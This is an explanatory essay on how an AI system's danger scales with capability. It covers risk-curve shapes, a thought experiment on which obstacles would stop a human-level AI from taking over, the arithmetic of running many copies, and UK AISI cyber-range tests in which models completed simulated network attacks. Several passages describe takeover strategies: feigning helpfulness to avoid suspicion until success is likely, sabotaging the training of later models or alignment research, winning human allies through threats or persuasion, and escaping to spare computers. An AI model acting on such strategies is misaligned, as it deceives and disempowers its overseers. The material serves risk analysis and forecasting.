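# How the danger of an AI system changes as it becomes more capable

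## What it means to plot an AI's danger against its capability

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the disagreement in the field comes down to how a system's danger changes with its capability. Most researchers expect danger to increase with capability, but they disagree about at what level of capability most of the increase will come, and some doubt that danger increases at every level.

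*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses an AI system about as good as a person at understanding the world and making plans. Most of the post examines which of the obstacles that keep people from taking over the world would also stop such a system. It also offers a guess about systems somewhat better than that, which is that the risk increases "pretty steeply as we turn up the dial".

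The post presents this as an intuition and gives three reasons for it. Security holes are not terribly hard for good security engineers to find. The best machine-learning engineers are far better than average ones. AI models still gain so much from extra computing power that doubling the computing budget might take a system from below human level to far above it.

The reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The two about engineers concern how much people differ in ability. If an excellent engineer can open a lock that a decent one can't, then a small increase in skill greatly increases what a system could get away with, and the curve is steep. The remark about computing power concerns how quickly a developer can move a system along the curve, which could be fast even if the curve is gentle.

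### What goes into danger

The risk curve plots an AI system's danger against its capability. Capability means what the system can do when it tries, as measured on tasks and compared with people. Danger means the chance that the system causes serious harm, weighted by the harm's severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as a thousand certain deaths.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects the simple inference from "more capable" to "more dangerous", and separates capability from factors such as autonomy, outside access and misaligned objectives. For most purposes, a coarser division into ability, propensity and affordances is enough. Ability is the part of a system's capability that a particular harm requires. Propensity is how often the system does something harmful or unauthorised when it could. Affordances are the access,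 tools, permissions and running time that people give the system.

An invented example shows how the parts work together. A small firm lets an AI agent handle its invoices, and the harm is an unauthorised transfer of the firm's money. The agent runs 1,000 times a year with access to the bank account. It attempts such a transfer in one run out of a hundred, and half of those attempts get past the bank's checks, so the firm loses money about five times a year. If the agent is too clumsy to get past the checks, the losses stop. If half its attempts still succeed but it makes an attempt only once in a million runs, the firm can expect one theft in two thousand years. If the firm removes the agent's access to the account, its skill and its tendency to attempt transfers no longer matter much.

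We therefore can't tell from a low figure for danger which part is keeping it low. This matters because the parts change at different speeds. Retraining the agent may take months, whereas someone can restore its access to the account in a minute.

The arithmetic above multiplies the parts, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against taking that too literally. A product is zero if any one factor is zero, yet a system with no direct access to anything can still have effects through the people who act on its output. The invoice agent, for example, could write a convincing message to the clerk who controls the account. The parts also change as capability grows, since firms tend to give more access to systems that work well. A curve that holds propensity and affordances fixed may therefore look quite different from one that lets them change as they do in practice.

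The steepness claim belongs to the first kind. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* fixes propensity by assuming an AI that pursues some goal about as effectively as it can, with none of the human values that would hold a person back. Whether real systems near human level will be like that is a separate dispute. *Success without dignity* considers it plausible that the alignment problem, getting a system to aim at what its developers intend, will be easy or even nonexistent for roughly human-level systems, but also that it will be extremely hard. If it is easy, low propensity could keep danger near zero at the capability level where *How dangerous is human-level AI?* expects it to rise steeply.

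### Three scales, and the trouble with "steep"

Capability has no natural unit, and three scales do most of the work.

The first is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then runs a model on them and finds the length at which the model's success rate crosses 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

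The research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name a score of 167. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126.

Elo ratings, which are used in chess, measure players' strength relative to each other. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win a share of the game points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). That share is about 76% for a 200-point gap and about 91% for a 400-point gap. The formula depends only on the gap, so a 400-point gap means the same odds between two beginners as between two champions.

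The same progress has a different shape on each of these scales. A horizon that doubles from one hour to two, then four, then eight, forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up equal space, but curves sharply upward on an ordinary axis. Calling a curve "steep" is therefore only meaningful if the scale is specified.

An imaginary Go program gains the same amount of strength every time its training time grows tenfold, so it improves as much between the first minute and the tenth as between minute 100 and minute 1,000. Plotted against the logarithm of computation, its progress is a straight line. Plotted against days, it goes from beginner to master within the first day. *AGI Ruin* gives a real example that looks similarly abrupt. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after "a day or so" of playing against itself.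 That is a good reason not to count on a long pause at human level, at least in a game, but it doesn't show how the gain was spread over the computation within that day.

People disagree about how to space a scale of general intelligence. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a made-up scale with chimpanzees at 30, the "village idiot" at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. A machine that gains two points a year would climb slowly, taking 15 years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot and another 70 to reach Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, instead makes the distance from village idiot to Einstein tiny compared with the distance from chimpanzee to village idiot. A commenter in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [April 2023]* (2023) tried to turn this into a forecast, counting OpenAI's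 early model GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as already above the village idiot, so that Einstein should follow comparatively soon. The forecast depends on where those two models belong on the scale, which nobody knows how to measure.

The vertical axis has the same problem. A rise from one chance in a million to one in a thousand multiplies the danger by a thousand, but it is invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

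### Why human level is a range

The steepness claim is about what happens around human level, a term that can refer to more than one point on the capability axis. The reference page *human level ai*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and notes that several variants need to be distinguished. Here it means, more loosely, a system about as good as a capable person at understanding the world and making plans, though uneven across skills. Far-above-human AI, or superintelligence, outperforms the best people by a wide margin in nearly all intellectual work.

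People vary widely in ability, and one commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes a gigantic range of performance even within the top 1%. The post predicts that advanced systems will be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. It says human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual human, depending on the surroundings.

Causing a given harm requires particular skills. An AI does not need to be able to fold a shirt or judge a poem to break into a computer network. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues more generally that AI systems can be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything. A system's average ability may therefore be a poor guide to its danger, and its weakest skill matters only if the harm depends on that skill.

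*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that human level is a narrow target. Any one of many advantages, such as speed or the ability to run on more hardware, could be enough to carry a system with human-level scientific ability past people. The system would stay near human level long enough for society to adapt only if none of them did. This is a strong argument against AI staying at a single level of capability for long, but a weaker one against it spending a long time in a wide range where it is already superhuman in some skills and held back by others.

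### Four shapes the curve could take

The simplest possible curve is a steady rise, in which each step in capability adds about as much danger as the last. If danger rose this way, successive models tested on the same obstacles with the same access would each get past a few more than the one before, and real incidents would gradually get worse.

The steepness claim is that the curve stays flat until somewhere near human level, then becomes steep. Danger could follow such a curve if an AI's plan has many steps that all have to work. Another commenter under *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that an AI trying to take over the world might face a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. If the obstacles are independent, the calculation is as follows.

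| Chance that each obstacle stops the attempt | Chance of getting past all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.5% | about 1 in 150 |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

A seemingly small improvement in reliability at each step, from 99% to 99.9%, takes the whole plan from almost certain to fail to quite likely to succeed. The commenter adds that with a thousand such AIs, one might succeed. At the odds in the first row, a thousand independent attempts have about a 4% chance of at least one success, so adding more AIs helps far less than making each one more skilled. Real obstacles are not independent, and one very hard obstacle would completely change these odds.

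Evidence for this shape would be that models get better at single steps for several generations without ever completing the whole task, and then complete successes jump within a generation or two. Data from the flat stretch cannot distinguish this curve from one that stays flat for good, so a test that counts only complete successes gives almost no warning.

The last row of the table suggests an S-shape, since a chance that has reached 90% has little room left to grow. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a formula with this shape. It adds up scores for several risk factors, adds further terms for pairs of factors that act together, and feeds the total u into the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). As u goes from −8 to −4, the output rises by less than two percentage points; from −4 to 4, it rises from about 2% to 98%. The formula shows that danger can rise steeply without a sudden threshold, but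 they have not fitted it to data, so it is not evidence that danger actually rises this way. Evidence for an S-shape over a curve that keeps climbing would have to come from beyond the bend, where a more capable model does barely better than its predecessor at the same task. The danger could also level off very high up. *The Problem* does not consider human level a limit for AI and expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

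The last candidate is a hump, with danger highest at middling capability. A middling system might be able to do damage without foreseeing it, while a more capable one would foresee the damage and hold back. More generally, the propensity to do harm could fall faster than the ability to do it grows. Evidence for this curve would be newer, more capable models doing less total harm with the same access. That total has to account for severity, because if harmful acts become ten times rarer but a hundred times worse, danger has risen tenfold. The improvement would also have to hold when the model has no sign that it is being tested, since a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

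### Barriers, escape and takeover

Some barriers are circumstantial. They hold only because of facts that could easily be different, such as that nobody has found a certain bug yet or that the system has no spare computers within reach. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives these barriers a large role, because for many specifics a small change makes the difference between "can't escape" and "escaped". Other limits apply to any intelligence. No player can force a win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and no signal can travel faster than light.

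More capability can remove a circumstantial barrier, but so can luck or an administrator's mistake, and the same model may be harmless in one company's network and dangerous in another's. To attribute the difference to capability, a tester has to test the weaker and stronger models against the same barrier in the same surroundings. Binding limits would make the curve level off below certainty. It is hard to tell the two kinds of barrier apart in advance, because a circumstantial barrier with an undiscovered bug looks much like a binding one.

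It also matters whether the barrier stands in the way of escape or takeover. Escape means that a system acts or runs outside the computers and permissions its operators gave it. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over the world and people cannot take it back. The LessWrong post defines takeover as a world in which the AI has sole control over the future, and gives the killing of all humans as one example. Sienicki and Sienicki describe another form, permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but have no realistic way to regain influence over where civilisation goes.

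An AI may need only one gap in one set of defences to escape, but to take over it would also have to keep withstanding everything people do in response. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not automatically support the other steps, so each outcome needs its own curve. The curve for escape could already be steep at a level of capability where the curve for takeover is still close to flat.

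## A human-level AI that wants to take over: which obstacles hold

No person has ever taken over the world, although many have tried. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* uses a thought experiment to examine whether each obstacle that stopped them would also stop a computer program of the same ability.

The program runs on an ordinary modern computer and pursues some goal as effectively as it can. The traditional example is making as many paperclips as possible. More control over the world would let it make more paperclips, so it has a reason to seek control, as it would with many other goals.

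### The obstacles one by one

The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each obstacle is circumstantial.

| What stops people | Does it stop software of the same ability? | Circumstantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | No, by assumption | Not tested |
| Exhausting effort | Probably not | Exists only if developers build it in |
| Fear of failure | Sometimes | Yes: depends on the odds and on what the AI has to lose |
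| Too little skill or wealth | Quite possibly | Partly: skill is not, access to the outside world is |
| Fragile bodies | Only while it can't copy itself | Yes |
| Limited self-improvement | Partly | Partly: copying takes access, redesign takes skill |
| Competition from equals | Yes | Yes: depends on who else has such systems |
| Mutual restraint | Weakly | Yes: depends on whether either side can check the other's promises |

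Unwillingness probably stops more people from trying to take over than anything else does. Most want everyone to have a say, or want a quiet life. The experiment assumes an AI that wants to take over, but *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) doubts that real systems have to want this. An AI might behave like someone who is trying to make a supermarket chain profitable, without treating the rest of the world as a means to profit. A goal that ends soon also gives little reason to gather power. For example, a player who mostly cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time building up resources. If Grace is right, unwillingness would protect people from many AI systems too, and the other obstacles would matter only for the rest.

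Fragility is the clearest case of a circumstantial barrier. Anyone can die in a car accident, however clever they are. A program stored in one place is even easier to destroy, because someone only has to delete its files. Once it has copied itself to other computers, it is much less fragile than a person, because deleting one copy achieves very little.

Copying also helps with self-improvement, because a program can alter a copy of itself and go back to the original if the change turns out badly. People can't back up their brains before trying a change, and they can't see much of how their brains work. But if the program's design resembles today's neural networks, improving it is hard. The program would have to be as skilled as the engineers who build such systems, and at first it would progress about as fast as they do.

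A human-level AI would also depend on the people it wanted to displace. If it killed everyone, it would soon run out of electricity and working hard drives, so it would first have to secretly learn how to maintain both. This dependence is a serious barrier to human extinction at this level of ability, but a weaker barrier to takeovers in which people survive and keep running the power stations.

Competition would limit a human-level AI much as it limits people. Others quickly take any new opportunity, those who help someone rise want a share of the gains, and the rest try to hold back anyone who gets too far ahead, for example through taxes. A human-level AI could start an online business, but it would have no reason to expect better results than the average founder. If one such system exists, there are probably many others, and some will already have taken the best opportunities.

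The weakest of the remaining obstacles is mutual restraint. People of roughly equal strength often do better by leaving each other alone than by risking everything on a fight. But an AI that proposed a truce would reveal that it had been considering a fight, which would give people a strong reason to switch it off. Neither side could inspect the other well enough to trust a promise. People usually build trust through repeated dealings, which doesn't work well if a single betrayal could decide who wins.

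### The long gap between the idea and the ability

*How dangerous is human-level AI?* also argues that an AI would recognise takeover as valuable long before it could achieve it. People can imagine far more than they can bring about, and the same should be true of any AI that makes plans. A person can picture owning every business in the world and see that it would make them rich, while knowing that it won't happen.

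Its behavior in the meantime would depend on how it weighs the odds. Suppose a paperclip-making AI runs one factory, which will make 100,000 paperclips before the engineers shut the AI down at the end of the year. If it tries to take over and fails, it makes none. If a successful takeover were worth a million paperclips, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 10%. If success were worth a trillion, the chance would only need to be above one in ten million. An AI that valued success that highly would try even with almost no chance of success, and people would see many failed attempts before a successful one. The post leaves open how many human-level systems would accept an argument that depends so heavily on the size of the prize.

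The calculation changes if the AI can wait. If an attempt to take over has a 1% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in five years, the AI does far better to wait. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes this strategy in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The AI would be as helpful and honest as it could, avoid suspicion, and let people put it in charge of more and more. But an AI that expects a newer model to replace it has less to gain by waiting.

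Good behaviour from an AI system that is almost capable of taking over is poor evidence of good aims, because a system waiting for its chance would behave just like a harmless one until it could win. But a weaker system may already have the idea of taking over while being too clumsy to act on it or hide it. Researchers could look for signs of this in weaker systems and test remedies on them. This would work only if systems start planning a takeover well before they are skilled enough to hide the plan.

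### The arithmetic of copies

So far the experiment has mostly concerned a single program. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky argues that human-level AI would come as many programs, and that their number alone would make them dangerous. He puts aside why AI systems would turn against people and asks only whether they could win if they did.

The argument rests on the fact that developers need far more computing power to train a model than to run it. Once training is over, the same computers are free to run copies. If training took C arithmetic operations and one copy needs r operations per second, the computers can provide C / r seconds of running time for the same effort. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that correspond to human-level AI arriving around 2036:

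- C = 10^30 operations to train the model
- r = 10^14 operations per second to run one copy
- C / r = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had. He thinks a population as large as humanity's, with human skills and a shared wish to displace people, would be a problem for all of civilisation.

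In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says that the entire case for extreme concern about AI can be made without supposing that any system will ever be smarter than a person. This makes the case easier to argue, because we have a better idea of what 300 million capable people could do than of what a far more intelligent mind could do.

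The number itself is less certain. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, objects that Karnofsky counts operations but leaves out memory. Its example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained on about 1,024 graphics chips. Those chips could run about 125,000 copies at once if operations were the only limit. But each copy needs 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip has only 32, so the chips can hold only about 90 copies. The essay allows that better engineering might raise this a hundredfold, but that is still far fewer copies than Karnofsky's method gives.

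Memory does matter, but 90 is too low as a count of workers. It is the number of complete copies of the model that fit in the chips' memory, and one loaded copy can handle many conversations at once, which is how companies serve chatbots to large numbers of users. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, so the true figure lies between the two extremes.

Copies might also be slow. A commenter under *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests that for some decades computers might run a human-level mind at a fiftieth of human speed. Developers would probably pay for the first such system long before it could run at a useful pace. If the rest of Karnofsky's calculation stayed the same, his 300 million copies would do the work of six million people. That is still an enormous workforce, but it would be poor at tasks that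 need quick reactions. But *The Problem* notes that present systems already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person, so AI descended from them looks unlikely to start slow.

The amount of computation needed to run each copy is the more serious uncertainty, because doubling it halves the number of copies. If a human-level system needed a thousand times as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumes, but no more to train, the 300 million copies would shrink to 300,000. The danger would then depend much more on what each copy could do and how well the copies worked together.

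### Many copies with one aim

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* focuses on how well such AIs would work together. Its example is a colony of "ems", human minds run as software, all copied from one original. They would share values and might therefore coordinate extraordinarily well. They could test changes to their own minds on spare copies and run faster than people do. The post's guess is that such a colony could kill everyone without first becoming superintelligent, if it took control of its servers and had enough computing power for many fast copies.

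Nintil reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a company the size of Google whose staff can read each other's thoughts, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times as fast as other people. Large organisations lose much of their effort to meetings, managers, office politics and staff turnover. According to the essay, an organisation without those losses could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time. Nintil doubts that the number of copies matters much, since one fast system with a good memory and a talent for planning could do the same.

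One commenter on the ems argument objects that this is no longer human-level AI, because something equivalent to all of humanity with perfect coordination is a superintelligence, whatever the ability of each part. The objection is partly about words, but it matters for the risk curve. Adding copies or speeding them up increases the AI's hardware and running time, which are affordances, without changing the skill of each copy. A single point on the capability axis therefore covers both one slow program and a hundred million fast ones. If someone claims that human-level AI is dangerous, it makes sense to ask how many copies they have in mind.

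The assumption of shared aims also needs support. Copies of one model start out identical but can still want different outcomes. If each copy cares about finishing its own task, copies with different tasks may compete for the same computers. Another commenter suspects that the first AGIs will be much less inclined than people to make long-term plans for power, because evolution selected for such planning and training may not.

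The fact that nobody has wiped out humanity is almost no evidence of how hard it would be, because hardly anyone has patiently tried. Many people have tried to wipe out a particular group, though. In the discussion under the post, one commenter is reassured by how few of them succeeded, and another replies that it is more worrying that some did.

### Where human power comes from

Grace's main objection to this kind of argument is that people do not owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has the advantage because he can use the stored discoveries of millions of other people and trade with them. An AI with the intelligence of a person and nothing else would probably do about as well as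 Alice.

A somewhat cleverer AI would not automatically be much better at taking over. Someone twice as capable as their neighbours can buy a larger share of the technology everyone uses, but they don't get technology that is twice as good. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far too small to let them take over the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

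Society also decides how much of its collective power each member can use. An AI might have no right to own property, sign contracts, vote or hold office, and its owners would normally keep whatever it earned. Employers might prefer a person with good software to an AI whose aims nobody can verify, even if the AI did the job slightly better. These barriers are circumstantial, but people control them.

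In some ways the AI is better off than Alice. It could learn a great deal of what humanity knows by reading, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. She doesn't rule out that a large set of AI systems could together outdo a large number of people. She thinks it is reasonable to worry about AI and rejects only the claim that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

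Grace and Karnofsky disagree less than they first appear to. Both think that the total amount of work matters more than how brilliant any one mind is. If the Manhattan Project took three years, it used about 300,000 person-years of labour, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies would supply a thousand times that in one year. The copies would still need factories, materials and time for experiments. Grace and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how much of that labour would serve the AI systems' own aims. Grace expects nearly all of it to go into the ordinary economy, for the benefit of the systems' owners. If she is right, a huge AI workforce might have very little power of its own.

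Karnofsky does not think that ownership, or the ability to switch the systems off, would protect people for long. A large population of AI systems might win human allies through persuasion, threats or honest bargains, and those allies could own property and rent servers in their own names. The systems might also appear to work for a company while using its computers for something else. These examples are speculative, and Cold Takes presents them as illustrations, but they show why legal ownership is a weak barrier. It holds only while the owners know what their computers are doing and nobody is willing to help the AI systems.

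A commenter on the original thought experiment notes that building an army takes more than teaching people to shoot. Someone also has to stop the soldiers from stealing supplies, changing sides or overthrowing their commander, and states and companies have spent a very long time learning how to manage such problems. Loyal copies of the AI would make much of that knowledge unnecessary, and the commenter suggests that a few of them in critical positions might be enough. A human ruler could benefit from this as much as a rogue AI could.

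### Would many AI systems keep each other in check?

Cold Takes argues that if many companies and governments had human-level AI, this would protect people only if the systems were on different sides. In that case, no single system would have much of an advantage, and the others could help to stop it. But if AI systems in general had different aims from people and were willing to cooperate with each other, having many of them would make things worse, because all the AI systems would be competing against all the people.

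It is a big assumption that the AI systems would cooperate, however, and Karnofsky later gave this difficulty more weight. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AI systems, such as those at different companies. He still thinks people would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he expects that if several careful companies had trustworthy AI, they could use it to detect and counter the other systems.

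This barrier is therefore stronger when the systems are more varied. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share whatever faults its training produced, so they provide much less of a check than a thousand systems with separate origins. Karnofsky doesn't expect much help from early warnings either. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, where people can go from keeping quiet to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them.

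### What people could do with human-level AI

If human-level AI had already existed for some time before a stronger system appeared, people would have had a chance to study human-level systems, learn which precautions worked and use the systems for safety work. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that in some ways he hates the idea of leaving the alignment problem to AI, but that it really could work. In a few months, huge numbers of human-level systems might do as much alignment research as people would do in thousands of years. They could also help to measure how dangerous other systems were and to keep those systems under control. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and the argument suits companies that want to go on building AI, which is reason to examine it carefully but not to dismiss it.

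*The Problem* is much less hopeful. It argues that many alignment problems won't show up in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on the first attempt that matters. It also predicts that progress will pass through human level quickly, which would leave little time to solve them.

A lot depends on which comes first, the wish to take over or the ability to do it. If AI systems start to scheme while they are still far too weak to succeed, researchers can catch them and improve their methods through trial and error. If systems become extremely capable before they have any such wish, people will have honest and very able help for a while. The worst case is that the wish and the ability arrive close together, or that the wish comes early in systems that are already good at concealing it.

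In that last case the helpers would be a danger. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that an early AI with bad aims might do best by interfering with the training of later models, or with the alignment research it had been asked to assist. A remedy that worked on a weak system might also fail on a strong one. Even so, people would have far more chances to find their mistakes if AI stayed at human level for years rather than weeks. The danger of far-above-human AI therefore depends partly on how quickly developers reach that level and on what they do before then.

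### One level of ability, many levels of danger

Nintil points out that an AI in the middle of the Amazon jungle, inside its own small datacentre, could do nothing of interest. It would also be severely limited in seventeenth-century London. It becomes dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computing power and where people deal with each other through screens, so a program can pass for a person.

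Even in the present world, no setting is safe in every respect. Karnofsky compares two. In one, companies run AI everywhere, and the systems mainly need to find a way to coordinate and a place where nobody can shut them down. In the other, people allow only a few systems to run and leave most of the world's computers free for other uses. This looks safer, and it does make coordination harder for the AI systems. But Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls this second world "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because any single system that got out could copy itself onto those computers and face little competition for them.

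Because of this dependence on surroundings, human-level AI covers a wide range of the risk curve. A lone program on a guarded computer, which an engineer can delete at any time, is near the bottom of that range, and millions of copies with one aim and plenty of hardware are near the top. Each copy is no more capable than the lone program, so at this level a change in surroundings can matter more than a modest gain in skill.

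Danger could still rise steeply with skill, because a capable system may be able to change its own surroundings, for example by finding an unknown security hole. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that even an AI only as capable as the most capable people might easily find ways around obstacles that stop an AI of average human ability.

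## Two simulated company networks: how success changes from one model to the next

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks. Testers can compare AI models by giving each one the same range, access and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has done this with two simulated company networks called The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Its testers told the models to attack, so the results measure how well the models can attack a network, not how often they would do so on their own initiative.

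### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four connected parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

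In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished 3 of its 10 runs, the first time any model had finished one. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without finishing a run. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

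From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by a little over a third, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. Counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress before April, which fits a curve that stays flat and then rises steeply.

With only ten runs per model, a gap of three or more successes would turn up about a quarter of the time even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate. Some of the evidence that the newer version is better comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one got stuck in the office part of the network and never completed it.

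### How small gains at each step add up

The earlier calculation for a takeover attempt with a thousand obstacles also applies to an attack with 32 steps. If the steps are independent and each has the same chance p of working, the chance of completing the attack is p^32. The table illustrates this with made-up values of p.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
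| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99% fails a tenth as often. When failures are rare, the chance of completing all 32 steps of the attack is close to e^(−32f), where f is the chance of failing at each step. Halving f therefore raises the overall chance to roughly its square root.

Each time the model halves its mistakes, its chance of success rises to about the square root of what it was. A chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. On an ordinary chart, the first halving looks like no improvement, the middle ones look like dramatic improvements and the last ones look like modest improvements.

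On such a chain, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 would have to succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes 6 in 10 at about 98.4%. So the success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview could differ by only about two percentage points at each step.

The Last Ones doesn't fit this arithmetic perfectly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so if all 32 steps were equally hard, it should have completed the whole attack in about 22% of its runs. It completed none out of ten, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The first Mythos Preview finished 3 runs in 10, which should correspond to an average of about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. With so few runs, these differences could be chance, but they would also appear if some of the later steps are much harder than the rest.

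AISI's test of GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, is further evidence that the steps are unequal. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the next step was too difficult or the model was losing track of a long plan.

The difference affects the shape of the curve. Imagine an attack with 31 easy steps, each of which a model passes 99.9% of the time, and one hard step, which it passes 10% of the time. Its overall chance of success is just under 10%, and getting better at the easy steps can't raise it above 10%. If the next model passes the hard step 90% of the time, the overall chance rises to 87%. The curve is steep here because the model improved at a single skill, and the number of steps has little effect.

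### Measuring the chain by its length

Most tasks don't come with numbered steps, so it is often easier to measure a chain by how long it would take a person. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this kind, based on METR's measurements. It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. An agent's time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

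chance of success = 2^(−task length / time horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The second column of the next table applies the formula to a 160-hour task, or four working weeks for one person. The third column uses a gentler version of the formula. Both columns are illustrations, since nobody has measured success on an attack of this length.

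| Time horizon | Half-life model | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | 3% |
| 32 hours | 3% | 12% |
| 64 hours | 18% | 27% |
| 128 hours | 42% | 44% |

In the half-life model, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. When we plot this chance against doublings of the horizon, a longer attack shifts the curve to higher capability without making it steeper. Going from 10% to 50% always takes about 1.7 doublings, and going from 5% to 95% takes nearly six.

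In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for its shorter cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the models it tested later improved faster than that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the success rate would take about eight months to rise from 10% to 50%, and more than two years to rise from 5% to 95%. That is fast enough to make a yearly safety review out of date, but the rise would still take months.

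High reliability takes longer still to reach. An agent has a 90% chance of success only on tasks up to about a seventh as long as its time horizon, so it would need a horizon of about 1,050 hours, or half a working year, to complete a 160-hour attack that reliably.

### Whether failure works like a half-life

Under the half-life model, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the model implies, with agents failing more often at short tasks and less often at very long ones.

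Ord has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. This can be modelled by raising the ratio of task length to horizon to a power k below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits with k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The gentler version in the table uses 0.7, which hardly changes the last row but changes the first row a great deal. In a thousand attempts by an agent with a 16-hour horizon, a tester would expect to see one success under the half-life model and about thirty under the gentler version, which is a much clearer warning.

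Zhao argues, however, that curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because they pool many different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of any given length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and its failure rate stays constant within each task. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones. Its success rate then falls more slowly, because it still completes many of the easy ones. The pooled curve flattens even though the failure rate doesn't fall within any task.

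A gentle average curve could combine many steep curves for individual networks, each rising at a different level of capability. A particular company's network might then go from safe to vulnerable much faster than the third column of the table suggests.

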